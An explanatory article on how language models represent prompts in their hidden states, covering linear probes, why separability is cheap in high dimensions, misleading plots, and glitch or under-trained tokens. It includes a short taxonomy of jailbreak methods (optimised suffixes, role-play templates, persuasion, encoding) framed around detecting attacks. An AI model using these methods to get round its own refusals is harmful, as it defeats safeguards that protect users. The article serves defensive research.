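# How language models represent ordinary prompts, unusual tokens and jailbreaks

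## How a prompt becomes a point in a model's hidden states

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a piece of text, the prompt, and computes which word or part of a word is likely to come next. It turns the prompt into long lists of numbers, called vectors, changes them in a series of steps, and computes its output from the result. Just as two numbers give the position of a point on a sheet of paper, a vector of 4,096 numbers gives the position of a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Every prompt therefore has a position inside the model, and researchers can measure how close it is to other prompts.

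Much of this research concerns safety. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak prompt is a harmful request worded or embedded in other text so that the model answers it. Other prompts contain unusual tokens, fragments of text that hardly occurred in the model's training data, and some of these tokens make the model behave abnormally. If ordinary prompts, prompts with unusual tokens and jailbreak prompts fall in different places, a developer could catch an attack before the model starts to reply. Establishing that they do is difficult because, in thousands of dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any two small sets of points, whatever the points represent.

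### From text to hidden states

Before a prompt reaches the model, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that appears repeatedly in this research, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 entries. A typical tokenizer would split the prompt "How long do I boil an egg?" into eight tokens, one for each word and one for the question mark.

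The model has a table with one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. It replaces each token in the prompt with that token's row, called its embedding. In Llama 3.1 8B, each embedding has 4,096 numbers. An embedding depends only on the token, so "egg" has the same embedding in a recipe as in a biology textbook.

Context comes in through the layers, of which this model has 32. Each layer takes the vector h at a position and adds to it twice. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the step in a form that, with some details such as normalisation left out, comes to this:

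a = h + Attention(h and the vectors at earlier positions)

new h = a + MLP(a)

Attention brings in information from other positions. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted sum of the values. For example, the vector at "egg" can take in information from "boil". The MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network, then processes each position separately. Attention and the MLP each add their output to the existing vector rather than replacing it, so what an early layer contributes can persist to the end unless a later layer cancels it.

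A hidden state is the vector at one token position after one layer. An eight-token question produces 256 hidden states in a 32-layer model, so a researcher who wants a single point per prompt has to pick a position and a layer.

Most pick the last position. Attention runs only backwards, so the hidden state at "How" contains nothing about eggs, and only the one at the question mark draws on all eight tokens. The model also uses the last position to predict the next token. A final matrix converts the last layer's vector there into a score for every vocabulary entry, and the scores become probabilities. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) say they study the last position because it alone drives the prediction. In a chat model, the user's text sits inside a chat template, a frame of extra tokens that marks where the user stops and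 the reply begins. The last instruction token (the end of the user's text) and the last template token (the end of the frame) are therefore separate positions, and they can carry different information.

Another way to represent a prompt as a single point is to average the hidden states over all positions, as Du (2026) does in *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal*. The choice of layer also varies. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) leaves out the embeddings, because they mainly reflect the tokens themselves, and the final layer, because its vectors are so close to the next-word output.

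Nikolaou and colleagues proved that in standard models with random starting weights and ordinary training, two different prompts have different hidden states at the last position with probability one. Compressing a prompt into that single vector therefore preserves what distinguishes it from other prompts. The researchers also compared 100,000 prompts in about five billion pairs and found no two with the same hidden state. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between any two was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 at the middle layer and 0.620 after the last. Since any two prompts differ inside a model, finding that harmful and harmless prompts differ is not a discovery. The open question is whether prompts of one kind lie close together, and whether a simple rule can separate them from other prompts.

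### Directions, means and probes

The tools for answering it are easiest to follow with small numbers. Suppose a hidden state had two numbers instead of 4,096, and that three cooking questions and three sums landed at these points:

| Invented prompt | Hidden state | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| How do I make dough rise? | (1, 4) | −1.6 |
| How long do I boil an egg? | (2, 5) | −1.4 |
| What goes into pesto? | (3, 3) | 0.6 |
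| What is 17 times 4? | (5, 1) | 3.4 |
| What is half of 96? | (6, 2) | 3.6 |
| What is 250 minus 38? | (7, 0) | 5.6 |

The cooking questions average (2, 4) and the sums average (6, 1). Subtracting the first average from the second gives the difference in means, (4, −3). Its length, 5, is the distance between the two averages. Dividing by that length gives the unit vector (0.8, −0.6), which keeps only the direction. Moving a prompt's point in this direction makes it less like the cooking questions and more like the sums. Arditi and colleagues apply the same subtraction to harmful and harmless instructions, one layer and token position at a time.

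We calculate a prompt's position along the direction by multiplying each of its coordinates by the matching coordinate of the direction and adding the products. For the egg question, this gives 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 5 = −1.4. The last column of the table lists the results. Every cooking question scores at most 0.6 and every arithmetic question at least 3.4, so the two sets are linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary divides them without error. This boundary is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in more. Each set also occupies a region, a part of the space where prompts of one kind cluster. Regions can have any shape, and two distinct regions may have no flat boundary between them, as when one surrounds the other.

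A seventh prompt, "How much flour do I need for three loaves?", is at (6, 5). Its projection is 0.8 × 6 − 0.6 × 5 = 1.8. The midpoint between the two averages projects to 1.7, so this rule just barely classifies the prompt as a sum.

That rule is a simple linear probe, a classifier with a flat boundary that predicts a label from hidden states without changing the model. Another way to fit one is a support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin. Here, the support vector machine's boundary depends only on the closest pair of opposing points, (3, 3) and (5, 1). Its direction vector is (0.71, −0.71), only about eight degrees from the difference in means. Both probes sort the six original prompts perfectly. Yet the support vector machine groups the flour question with the cooking prompts, so separating the original prompts perfectly does not settle where a new one belongs.

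Besides distance, cosine similarity can measure how alike two hidden states are. It compares only the directions of the two vectors from the origin, and is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The two averages above have a cosine of 0.59, which makes cooking and arithmetic look fairly alike. Subtracting the overall average of the six points, (4, 2.5), from both lowers the cosine to −1. The problem is worse in real hidden states. Du notes that they cluster around one dominant direction, which inflates the cosine even between unrelated prompts, and that subtracting the overall average restores the contrast.

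Principal component analysis (PCA) finds directions without using labels. The first principal component is the direction along which the points spread out most, and each later component is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. For the six prompts, the first component is roughly (0.79, −0.61) and accounts for 95% of the variance, the usual measure of spread. It nearly matches the difference in means because the prompts in this toy case vary mainly in topic. If the prompts had differed far more in length than in topic, the first component would have followed length.

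### Where ordinary prompts lie

*Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest measurement of ordinary text. The researchers ran abstracts of scientific articles through 11 open models, from the smallest GPT-2 of 2019 to a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model of 2025. The abstracts came from six fields: computer science, electrical engineering and systems science, mathematics, physics, biology and statistics. Each field had between 14,560 and 20,000 abstracts, and no abstract belonged to more than one field. At every layer, the researchers took the hidden state at the last position and fitted a support vector machine for each of the 15 pairs of fields. They set the penalty on mistakes so high that the machine would make only those it could not avoid. They counted a pair as linearly separable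 if the machine made no mistakes.

| Model | Numbers in a hidden state | Separable pairs (of 15) | Mean accuracy at best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 0 | 96.7% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 1,024 | 0 | 97.5% |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 5 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 8 | 98.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 13 | 99.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,072 | 14 | 99.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 14 | 99.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 14 | 99.8% |
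| GPT-J 6B | 4,096 | 14 | 99.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 15 | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3 24B | 5,120 | 15 | 100% |

In the models with 14 separable pairs, the only inseparable pair was always computer science and electrical engineering, which share a lot of vocabulary. The smallest GPT-2 separated no pair completely, but about 97% of abstracts still fell on the correct side. The separation became clearer towards the final layers.

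Saglam and colleagues also found that fewer than 10% of the principal components often accounted for 90% of the variance in the hidden states of abstracts from the same field. Some of the remaining components, though small, tracked finer distinctions, such as condensed-matter versus particle physics.

To test whether the models were only responding to giveaway words, the researchers masked words by their rarity in general English, starting with the rarest, and repeated the measurement in the two models that had separated every pair. Computer science and electrical engineering merged at the lightest masking, a threshold of 10%. The other pairs stayed largely separable up to thresholds of 50 to 60%, beyond which the text could have come from any technical field. This suggests that the separation depends on something spread through the whole abstract rather than on a handful of terms, although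 the masking spares words that are common in general English but still typical of one field.

Prompts separate by instruction as well as by topic. Saglam and colleagues took questions from three standard benchmarks and presented each one twice, once with an added sentence asking for step-by-step reasoning. Although that sentence is only about 15 tokens long, the two versions separated even more readily than the scientific fields did. They then steered the models by adding the difference between the two versions' mean hidden states to the hidden state at the last position of plain questions. In the sample of answers they read, the models often began to reason step by step without the instruction. Steering of this kind is better evidence than separation alone that a model's output depends on a direction.

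When the hidden states of prompts separate by wording, it is easy to mistake this for a difference in how the model reasons. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning problems with 100% accuracy at layer 32 of the model, and a plot showed three clean clusters. The format of the prompts explained all of the separation, and the model's reasoning did not vary with the category.

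Du reached a compatible result with short questions. In three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, mathematical, factual and programming prompts formed separate clusters. Du then paired answerable questions with near-identical unanswerable ones, such as the currency of Japan with the currency of Atlantis. The unanswerable factual questions stayed in the factual cluster, and their distance from its centre did not reliably distinguish them from answerable ones, though ten pairs are too few to rule out a weak effect. In mathematics, a random unanswerable question was farther from the centre of the answerable ones than a random answerable question about 80% of the time, where chance would give 50%. This difference was greatest between the second and fifth layers and shrank afterwards, whereas the separation between topics grew with depth.

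### Why separation is cheap in many dimensions

Saglam and colleagues left economics and quantitative finance out of their comparison because each field had fewer than 4,000 abstracts. Some of the models have more dimensions than either field had abstracts, and the researchers judged that this would make separability trivial. Their reasoning goes back to a result that the information theorist Thomas Cover published in 1965.

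Cover counted labellings. Take p points in N dimensions and give each one of two labels; there are 2^p ways to do it. For how many of them does a flat boundary through the origin divide the two labels without error? Cover assumed only that the points are in general position, which means that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent: none is a weighted sum of the others. Write C(p, N) for the answer. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives it by adding one point at a time. For some labellings of the old points, a dividing boundary can pass exactly through the new point. A tiny nudge then puts the new point on either side, so each such labelling yields two. Every other labelling yields one. A boundary that must pass through a given point has one degree of freedom less, so the number of labellings that count double is C(p, N − 1). This gives

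C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1)

and, working back to a single point,

C(p, N) = 2 × [the number of ways to choose at most N − 1 items from p − 1].

When p is no larger than N, the bracket includes every possible choice from p − 1 items and equals 2^(p−1), so C(p, N) is 2^p and every labelling is separable. When p is 2N, half of the labellings are separable. In high dimensions the separable fraction falls abruptly around p = 2N, so the textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) puts the expected number of separable points at twice the dimension. If the boundary need not pass through the origin, every labelling is separable for up to N + 1 points. On paper, for instance, a straight line can separate any three points that are not in a row, however they are labelled, but it cannot separate the corners of a square when opposite corners share a label.

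Suppose an experiment uses 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts (p = 200) in a model with 4,096 dimensions (N = 4,096). This is far inside the range where every labelling is linearly separable. There are about 1.6 × 10^60 ways to split the prompts into two labelled groups, and a flat boundary exists for each one, even if the researcher assigns the labels by tossing a coin. The linear separability of the harmful and harmless prompts is therefore no evidence that the model represents harm. The guarantee holds up to 4,096 prompts, and at 8,192 a random labelling still has an even chance of being separable.

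*RAPTOR* (2026) reports tests on six labelled datasets at each of 28 layers, and the training examples were linearly separable in 152 of the 168 cases. Performance on prompts outside the training set shows whether a probe has found a real pattern, because a boundary fitted to random labels will sort new prompts no better than chance. Even a probe that does well on new prompts from its own dataset can fail on prompts from others.

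Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, point out that the assumption of general position usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures. They split such data into pieces and show that the capacity is then twice the smallest number of dimensions that any piece spans. If the hidden states of 200 prompts lay exactly in a 50-dimensional subspace, the capacity would be 100 points, and a flat boundary would almost never fit coin-toss labels. Real hidden states lie close to such a subspace but not exactly in it. Saglam and colleagues measured some variance even in the minor components, and a boundary that only has to be perfect on the training prompts can use variation of any size.

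Chance is very unlikely to explain the topic result. Each comparison used between 31,000 and 40,000 abstracts, so even the model with the longest vectors had at least six abstracts per dimension, and at that ratio a random labelling is almost never separable. The trend in the table is harder to interpret. The smallest GPT-2 had more than 40 abstracts per dimension, and the largest Mistral model had no more than eight. Some of the increase from 0 pairs to 15 may come from longer vectors, which make separation easier, and some from better-organised knowledge of the fields. Larger models have both, so we can't distinguish the two effects from this comparison.

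### What a flat picture keeps and loses

A 4,096-dimensional space can't be plotted directly, so papers on this subject often use two-dimensional plots, most of them projections onto the first two principal components. An orthogonal projection never increases the distance between two points, so groups that are separate in the plot are at least as far apart in the full space. Groups that overlap in the plot may still separate along a later component if the property that distinguishes them accounts for little of the total spread.

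Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, plotted prompts about pleasant and unpleasant events in this way. At the final layer, the two kinds formed distinct clusters in models with more than 3,000 dimensions and overlapped in smaller ones. They took this as a sign that small models lack a linear representation of emotion. The plots alone could not show that, but their second experiment gave stronger evidence. Linear probes, tested on emotions absent from their training, were clearly more accurate in models with more than about 2,000 dimensions.

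The opposite error arises when the labels help to choose the projection. *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests* (2013) demonstrates this with pure noise. It draws two samples of 50 points from the same 1,000-dimensional normal distribution, fits a direction to tell them apart and plots the points along it. The two samples look well separated, and they do so again after a random shuffle of the labels and a new fit. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) explains the extreme case. Once the number of dimensions reaches the number of points minus one, some direction sends every point of one class to a single value and every point of the other class to another. A plot of 200 prompts along such a direction would show each class as a single point, however the prompts were labelled.

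Many plots use t-SNE or UMAP instead of either kind of projection. These methods arrange points on the page so as to keep neighbours together. t-SNE turns the distances from each point into probabilities that the others are its neighbours, then moves the points in two dimensions until the probabilities there match as well as possible. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the possible plots unchanged. Squared distances of 1 within a group and 9 between groups can give the same plot as 1,001 and 1,009, although in the second case the points are nearly equidistant and hardly form groups. So for any dataset with a clearly clustered plot, there is another with almost no clustering and an identical plot. t-SNE can also hide clusters. In one of their experiments, adding a single point made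 the plot stop showing two real groups. Points in high dimensions tend to be nearly equidistant, which makes t-SNE risky for hidden states. For this reason, Saglam and colleagues included no two-dimensional plots of their hidden states.

### The main kinds of jailbreak

Published taxonomies divide jailbreak prompts by method; *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) has seven families and *JailBound* (2026) has five. Four kinds recur in the geometric studies, and attackers also combine them. An optimised suffix is a string, usually unintelligible to people, that a search algorithm finds and the attacker appends to a harmful request (*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, 2025). A role-play template sets the request inside a fictional, educational or administrative scene that seems to justify it. Persuasion uses ordinary language to apply psychological pressure, such as an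 appeal to authority. Encoding puts the request into a cipher, another notation or program code so that its plain words no longer appear.

Each kind of jailbreak alters the tokens differently. A suffix adds a short stretch of gibberish, a template may add hundreds of fluent words, and an encoding removes the words that would mark the request as harmful. Fifteen extra tokens were enough to separate otherwise identical questions, so a jailbreak prompt may lie far from a plain harmful request simply because it is longer or stranger. To test whether the harmful aim contributes to that distance, a researcher needs harmless prompts with the same suffix, template or encoding.

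## Tokens the model hardly saw in training

Unusual tokens can shift a prompt's hidden states whether or not the prompt is harmful. The simplest case is a single token that rarely or never occurred in the model's training text. Such an under-trained token has a row in the embedding table, but training has hardly changed the numbers in that row. A glitch token is one that makes a model behave abnormally, often because it is under-trained. Researchers have sometimes treated glitch tokens and under-trained tokens as the same thing, although one common test for glitch tokens picks out hundreds of times as many tokens as a strict test for under-trained ones.

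### How a vocabulary acquires unused entries

Developers usually build the tokenizer before they train the model, and on a smaller body of text. Most use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes or characters and repeatedly adds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens to the vocabulary as a new token, until the vocabulary is full. A string that is frequent in the tokenizer's text therefore gets its own token even if it hardly occurs in the model's training text.

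GPT-2's vocabulary has several entries of this kind. One is " TheNitromeFan", which starts with a space, as many tokens do. It is a user name from a Reddit forum where people count upwards, one number per comment, and the most active members have posted tens or hundreds of thousands of times. The name is token 42,090, and token 42,089 is " TheNitrome", a shorter piece that byte-pair encoding built before the full name and then kept. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) found such leftovers among the under-trained tokens of many models.

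A single document can be enough to add a token to a tokenizer's vocabulary. Land and Bartolo could trace some of the under-trained tokens in StarCoder2, a model for writing code, because its developers published the tokenizer's training data. Several long tokens came from one document that illustrated how long a Java variable name can be.

### The discovery of the anomalous tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found such tokens by accident, as they describe in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. They were grouping the token embeddings of GPT-2 and of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that uses GPT-2's vocabulary. They used k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters, each around its own average, or centroid. Many of the clusters consisted of related words. To see what a cluster was about, they looked up the token nearest to its centroid,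 and the same few strings kept coming up: " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan", "cloneembedreportprint". These tokens rarely belonged to the cluster whose centroid they were nearest to.

Rumbelow and Watkins first guessed that the strange tokens had the shortest vectors, but this was wrong. They then guessed that the tokens lay nearest to the centroid of the whole vocabulary. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) reports the tokens' distances from the centroid in three models. The second guess held in two of them and failed completely in the third.

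| Model | Mean distance of all tokens from the centre | Typical distance of the extreme anomalous tokens | Their position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.39 | 1.53 | Nearest to the centre |
| GPT-J | 1.00 | 0.06 | Nearest to the centre |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.84 | 3.3 | Farthest from the centre |

In GPT-2 XL, the tokens nearest to the centre were very common ones such as " It", " been" and " There". In GPT-2 small, the 21 tokens that the researchers listed as nearest to the centre were all at distances between 1.530 and 1.537 from it, which suggests a common cause. But four of the 20 farthest tokens, including "inventoryQuantity" and "soDeliveryDate", were also on the researchers' list of anomalous tokens, so not all the anomalous tokens in that model were near the centre.

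The behaviour of these tokens attracted more attention than their position. Rumbelow and Watkins asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens, then gave the few thousand doubtful cases to ChatGPT, which left 374 tokens. They classed 241 as merely confusing, mostly fragments such as "ysics", which ChatGPT returned as "physics". The other 133 produced evasions, insults or unrelated words. For example, ChatGPT answered "distribute" when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp".

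GPT-2 and GPT-J have no training in following instructions, so Rumbelow and Watkins tested them with three worked examples of copying, followed by the string to copy. These are the numbers of correct copies:

| Model | Anomalous tokens (of 85) | English words (of 100) | Nonsense strings (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18 | 82 | 89 |
| GPT-2 XL | 43 | 98 | 94 |
| GPT-J | 17 | 100 | 100 |

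GPT-J copied every nonsense string, so strange-looking text was not the problem. A tokenizer splits most nonsense strings into short, familiar tokens but passes " SolidGoldMagikarp" to the model as a single unfamiliar one. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that a token is harder to copy when it lies close to the centre, which would explain why GPT-2 XL did better than the much larger GPT-J. Three models are too few to establish this, especially since they also differ in size and training.

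A plausible mechanism, at least for GPT-J, is that the first layer receives almost the same vector for " SolidGoldMagikarp" as for "EStreamFrame", so later layers have little information to tell them apart. Two tokens that each lie 0.063 from the centre can be at most 0.126 apart, while an ordinary token is 1.00 from the centre. This reasoning doesn't extend to GPT-2 XL, because two tokens that are both 3.3 from the centre could be side by side or on opposite sides of it.

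### Why the position differs between models

Training repeatedly adjusts each number in the model according to how it affected the prediction error. An embedding affects the error only when its token occurs in the text. If the token never occurs, its embedding keeps its random initial values unless the developers use weight decay, which shrinks the model's numbers slightly at every step. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, for example, each step multiplies the embedding by 0.99997, and after 100,000 steps about 5% of its length remains.

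Matters are different at the output, where the final matrix has a row e_i for each possible next token i. If h is the last hidden state and p_i the probability that the model gives to token i, the simplest form of training changes the row after each prediction by

Δe_i = −η (p_i − y_i) h

where η is the learning rate and y_i is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for every other. For a token that never occurs, y_i is always 0. Every step then moves its row a little way against h. Over many steps, the rows of all unused tokens move away from the average final hidden state, and so in a similar direction.

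GPT-2 has tied embeddings, meaning that it uses one table for both input and output, so output training moves the rows even of tokens that never occur in the input. GPT-J has separate tables, and its unused input rows stay small. If its trained input rows point in many directions, their average is also near zero, which would put the unused rows at the centre.

Tying can explain a difference between GPT-J and GPT-2, but not the reversal between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL, since both are tied. Rumbelow and Watkins proposed that the two models started from different initial values, but noted that they would need to know more about how OpenAI trained GPT-2 XL. The cause is still unknown.

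A commenter on their first post objected that the clusters were an artefact of GPT-2's training, in which tied embeddings had produced a pattern that belonged to the output side and would not carry over to GPT-3. GPT-J is evidence against part of this objection, because it does not tie its embeddings and its anomalous tokens are grouped even more tightly. The commenter was right that the tokens' positions reflect the training procedure, not what the strings mean. The positions are still useful if they reliably show which tokens the training text lacked.

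### Hubs in high-dimensional space

Rumbelow and Watkins also noticed that the anomalous tokens were among the nearest neighbours of almost any token they tried. A reader identified this as hubness: in high-dimensional data, a few points, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of a very large number of others. The reason lies in how distance works. If c is the centre of the data, the squared distance between two points x and y is

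|x − y|² = |x − c|² + |y − c|² − 2 (x − c)·(y − c)

In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated vectors are usually close to perpendicular, so the last term is small and the distance depends mainly on how far each point is from the centre. Two unrelated ordinary tokens in GPT-J, each 1.00 from the centre, are about 1.41 apart, while an anomalous token near the centre is only about 1.00 from either of them. Another ordinary token would be nearer than that only if its direction from the centre were within about 60 degrees of the first token's. The neighbour lists used cosine similarity instead of distance, but a similar effect occurs when a vector points in the average direction.

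Hubness also explains how k-means revealed these tokens. A cluster's centroid is an average, so it tends to lie closer to the overall centre than the cluster's members do, and a hub can easily be the token nearest to it. For the same reason, an anomalous token's closeness to an ordinary one is weak evidence that the two have anything in common.

### Measuring how little a token was trained

Land and Bartolo turned the effects of training into two indicators. The first uses the output matrix. It requires some entries that are certain to be unused, such as rows beyond the end of the vocabulary or bytes that never occur in valid text. The average of their n output rows is

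u = (1/n) × (sum of the unused rows)

and the indicator for token i is the cosine distance of its row e_i from that average:

C_i = 1 − (e_i · u) / (|e_i| |u|)

A value near 0 means the row points in nearly the same direction as the unused ones. The second indicator is the length of the token's input embedding. It needs no reference entries, but it works only when the input and output tables are separate, and its reliability depends on weight decay and initial values.

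Neither indicator has a natural cut-off, so Land and Bartolo tested the 2% of tokens that ranked as most suspicious, using prompts that make a model very likely to repeat an ordinary token. They counted a token as confirmed if the model gave it a probability below 1% in every prompt.

The best check of the method comes from OLMo v1.7, an open model whose developers supplied each token's count in the training data. The indicators followed those counts across ten orders of magnitude. Land and Bartolo also ran the repetition test on all 49,575 eligible tokens of this model. 191 tokens failed, and 175 of them were among the 993 that the indicator had ranked highest. Tokens in that group were more than 500 times as likely to fail as the rest.

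| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed / tested | Confirmed share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 / 993 | 0.02% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 20 / 639 | 0.06% |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 / 999 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 / 999 | 0.40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 / 2,540 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 / 5,117 | 1.23% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 / 2,966 | 1.62% |

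The confirmed share was typically between 0.1% and 1%. This is probably an undercount for models such as Qwen1.5 32B. More than four-fifths of its tested tokens failed, so others probably lie just beyond the 2% limit.

Comparisons between models with the same tokenizer show that more tokens are under-trained when the model's training text differs from the tokenizer's. GPT-NeoX and its tokenizer were trained on the same dataset, and the model has only 10 confirmed under-trained tokens. OLMo uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different text, and it has at least 175. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is in the vocabulary of both GPT-J and GPT-2, but is confirmed as under-trained only in GPT-J. A list of under-trained tokens for one model therefore may not apply to others with the same tokenizer.

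Land and Bartolo also found that the length of the unused embedding rows depends on training settings. In OLMo v1.7, weight decay shrank them almost to zero. The first version of OLMo was trained without weight decay, and the length of a token's input embedding did not indicate whether the model had hardly seen that token in training. GPT-NeoX applied weight decay only to rows in use, which left the unused rows short but not near zero.

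### Whether glitch tokens cluster

In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested seven models and counted a token as a glitch token if a model failed to repeat it, spell it or state its length. They found 7,895 such tokens. In a two-dimensional UMAP plot of Llama 2 7B's embeddings, most of that model's glitch tokens appeared in a few groups. Their detection tool, *GlitchHunter*, is based on the assumption that glitch tokens lie close together in the embedding table. It links each token to its nearest neighbours, divides the resulting graph into clusters, tests samples from each cluster and searches further in the clusters that contain glitch tokens. In their evaluation, it found 63% of the glitch tokens on average.

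The plot is weak evidence because UMAP can exaggerate or hide groups. The same tool also did much worse in a later comparison. *GlitchProber* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) ran it on five models and measured an average recall of 27%, so the tool missed nearly three-quarters of the glitch tokens.

One reason may be that the definition includes many tokens that are not under-trained. Li and colleagues' examples include "doesn", the first part of "doesn't", and "wurden", a common German verb form, which one Llama 2 model repeated as "werden". Zhang and colleagues used only a repetition test, with a single prompt, and still classed 6,425 of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 7B's chat version as glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo's stricter procedure confirmed 20 in the base version. The two studies used different prompts and slightly different models, but that can hardly explain a 300-fold difference.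 Most of the 6,425 tokens probably occurred often enough in training, so there is no reason to expect their embeddings to be close together.

### An irregular embedding space

Descriptions of a region often assume that its points form a manifold, a smooth shape in which every small patch looks like flat space of the same dimension, as a small patch of a sphere looks like a plane. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested this assumption for the embeddings of four models.

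Their test counts how many tokens lie within a radius r of a given token. If the surroundings are flat and have dimension d, the count grows in proportion to r^d. Doubling the radius multiplies the count by four in two dimensions and by eight in three. Plotting the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the radius then gives a straight line with slope d. A significant change of slope at some radius means that the surroundings are not a smooth manifold, or at least that they curve very sharply. A second test allows for a fiber bundle, a more permissive structure in which the slope may fall as the radius grows, so only a significant increase in slope is evidence against it.

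| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Reject a manifold | Reject a fiber bundle (small radius / large radius) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 / 7 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 / 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 / 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 / 0 |

Only about one token in a thousand failed the manifold test, but a manifold has to be regular everywhere, so even a few failures are evidence against one. Passing the test also does not show that the other tokens lie on a manifold. The estimated dimension varied greatly from token to token, which is another reason to doubt that the embeddings form a single smooth surface.

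These irregular tokens are not the same as the under-trained ones. In GPT-2, all of them can occur only at the beginning of a word. In Pythia, nearly all were fragments with little meaning of their own. Robinson and colleagues attribute some of the irregularities to words with several meanings or grammatical roles, such as the common words "affect" and "monitor". Their result does affect the use of distance, because if the number of dimensions changes from place to place, a distance that marks a token as isolated in one part of the space may be normal in another.

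Robinson and colleagues also proved that irregularities can survive the layers. Suppose that a model reads w tokens, that its embeddings have ℓ numbers, and that all of them lie within a smooth surface of dimension d. For a generic transformer, roughly one without a special coincidence in its weights, the irregularities carry through to the output once someone collects m output tokens, where

m > 2wd/ℓ and m ≤ w

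For Mistral 7B, w and ℓ are both 4,096 and Robinson and colleagues' stricter estimate of d is 48, so 97 output tokens suffice. For GPT-2, the stricter estimate gives 1,038 tokens, more than the 1,024 that the model can read, so the theorem does not apply. The researchers predict that prompts with irregular tokens will produce less stable answers, but they leave the experiment to future work.

### Following glitch tokens through the layers

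Zhang and colleagues gave the chat version of Llama 2 7B the same repetition prompt with each of the 6,425 glitch tokens and with an equal number of normal ones. At every layer, they recorded the attention weights and two sets of intermediate values that the MLP multiplies together to control how much information passes through.

In some attention heads (the separate units that compute attention within a layer), the weights differed clearly between normal and glitch tokens. The weights for normal tokens had a smooth distribution concentrated at low values, while the distribution for glitch tokens was irregular. In an example from Qwen 7B, the weights were mostly below 0.2 for normal tokens and mostly above 0.8 for glitch tokens. When the researchers projected the MLP values onto two principal components, the normal tokens formed a dense group round a centre and the glitch tokens were scattered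 widely.

Zhang and colleagues compared layers using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values in one distribution must move to match another. In Llama 2, the distance between glitch and normal tokens was small in the early layers and largest in layers 19 to 31. They concluded that the model amplifies a slight initial disturbance. For the MLP values, part of the increase could come from scale, since even the closest pairs of ordinary prompts move apart with depth. Attention weights always lie between 0 and 1, so the increase in distance between them is more convincing evidence of amplification.

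The recorded values also made a better detector than the embeddings alone. Zhang and colleagues labelled 10% of a model's vocabulary with the repetition test, reduced the recorded values to 75 principal components and trained a support vector machine that can learn a curved boundary. On average across five models, the detector found 64% of the glitch tokens and misclassified the rest as normal. Its precision was 100%, but only because the procedure repeats the test on every suspected token and discards those that pass.

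An intervention gives better evidence that the deviations cause at least some of the failures. Zhang and colleagues identified MLP neurons that were active for more than 99% of normal tokens and others that were active for none. For glitch tokens, they strengthened the first set and weakened the second in selected layers (19 to 28 in Llama 2). This repaired about half of the glitch tokens on average.

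### Detection and repair in 2026

Newer detectors rely on fewer assumptions about where glitch tokens lie in the embedding space. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, 2026) searches for tokens that leave the model uncertain about what comes next, and does not require them to form a cluster. It measures this uncertainty by entropy, the sum of −p log p over all possible next tokens, where p is each token's probability. Entropy is zero if one token is certain and highest if all are equally likely. The search uses the gradient of the entropy, which shows how the entropy would change if the embedding moved slightly, to choose which nearby tokens in the embedding space to test. In ten models from five families, *GlitchMiner* found glitch tokens more accurately and with fewer queries than earlier methods.

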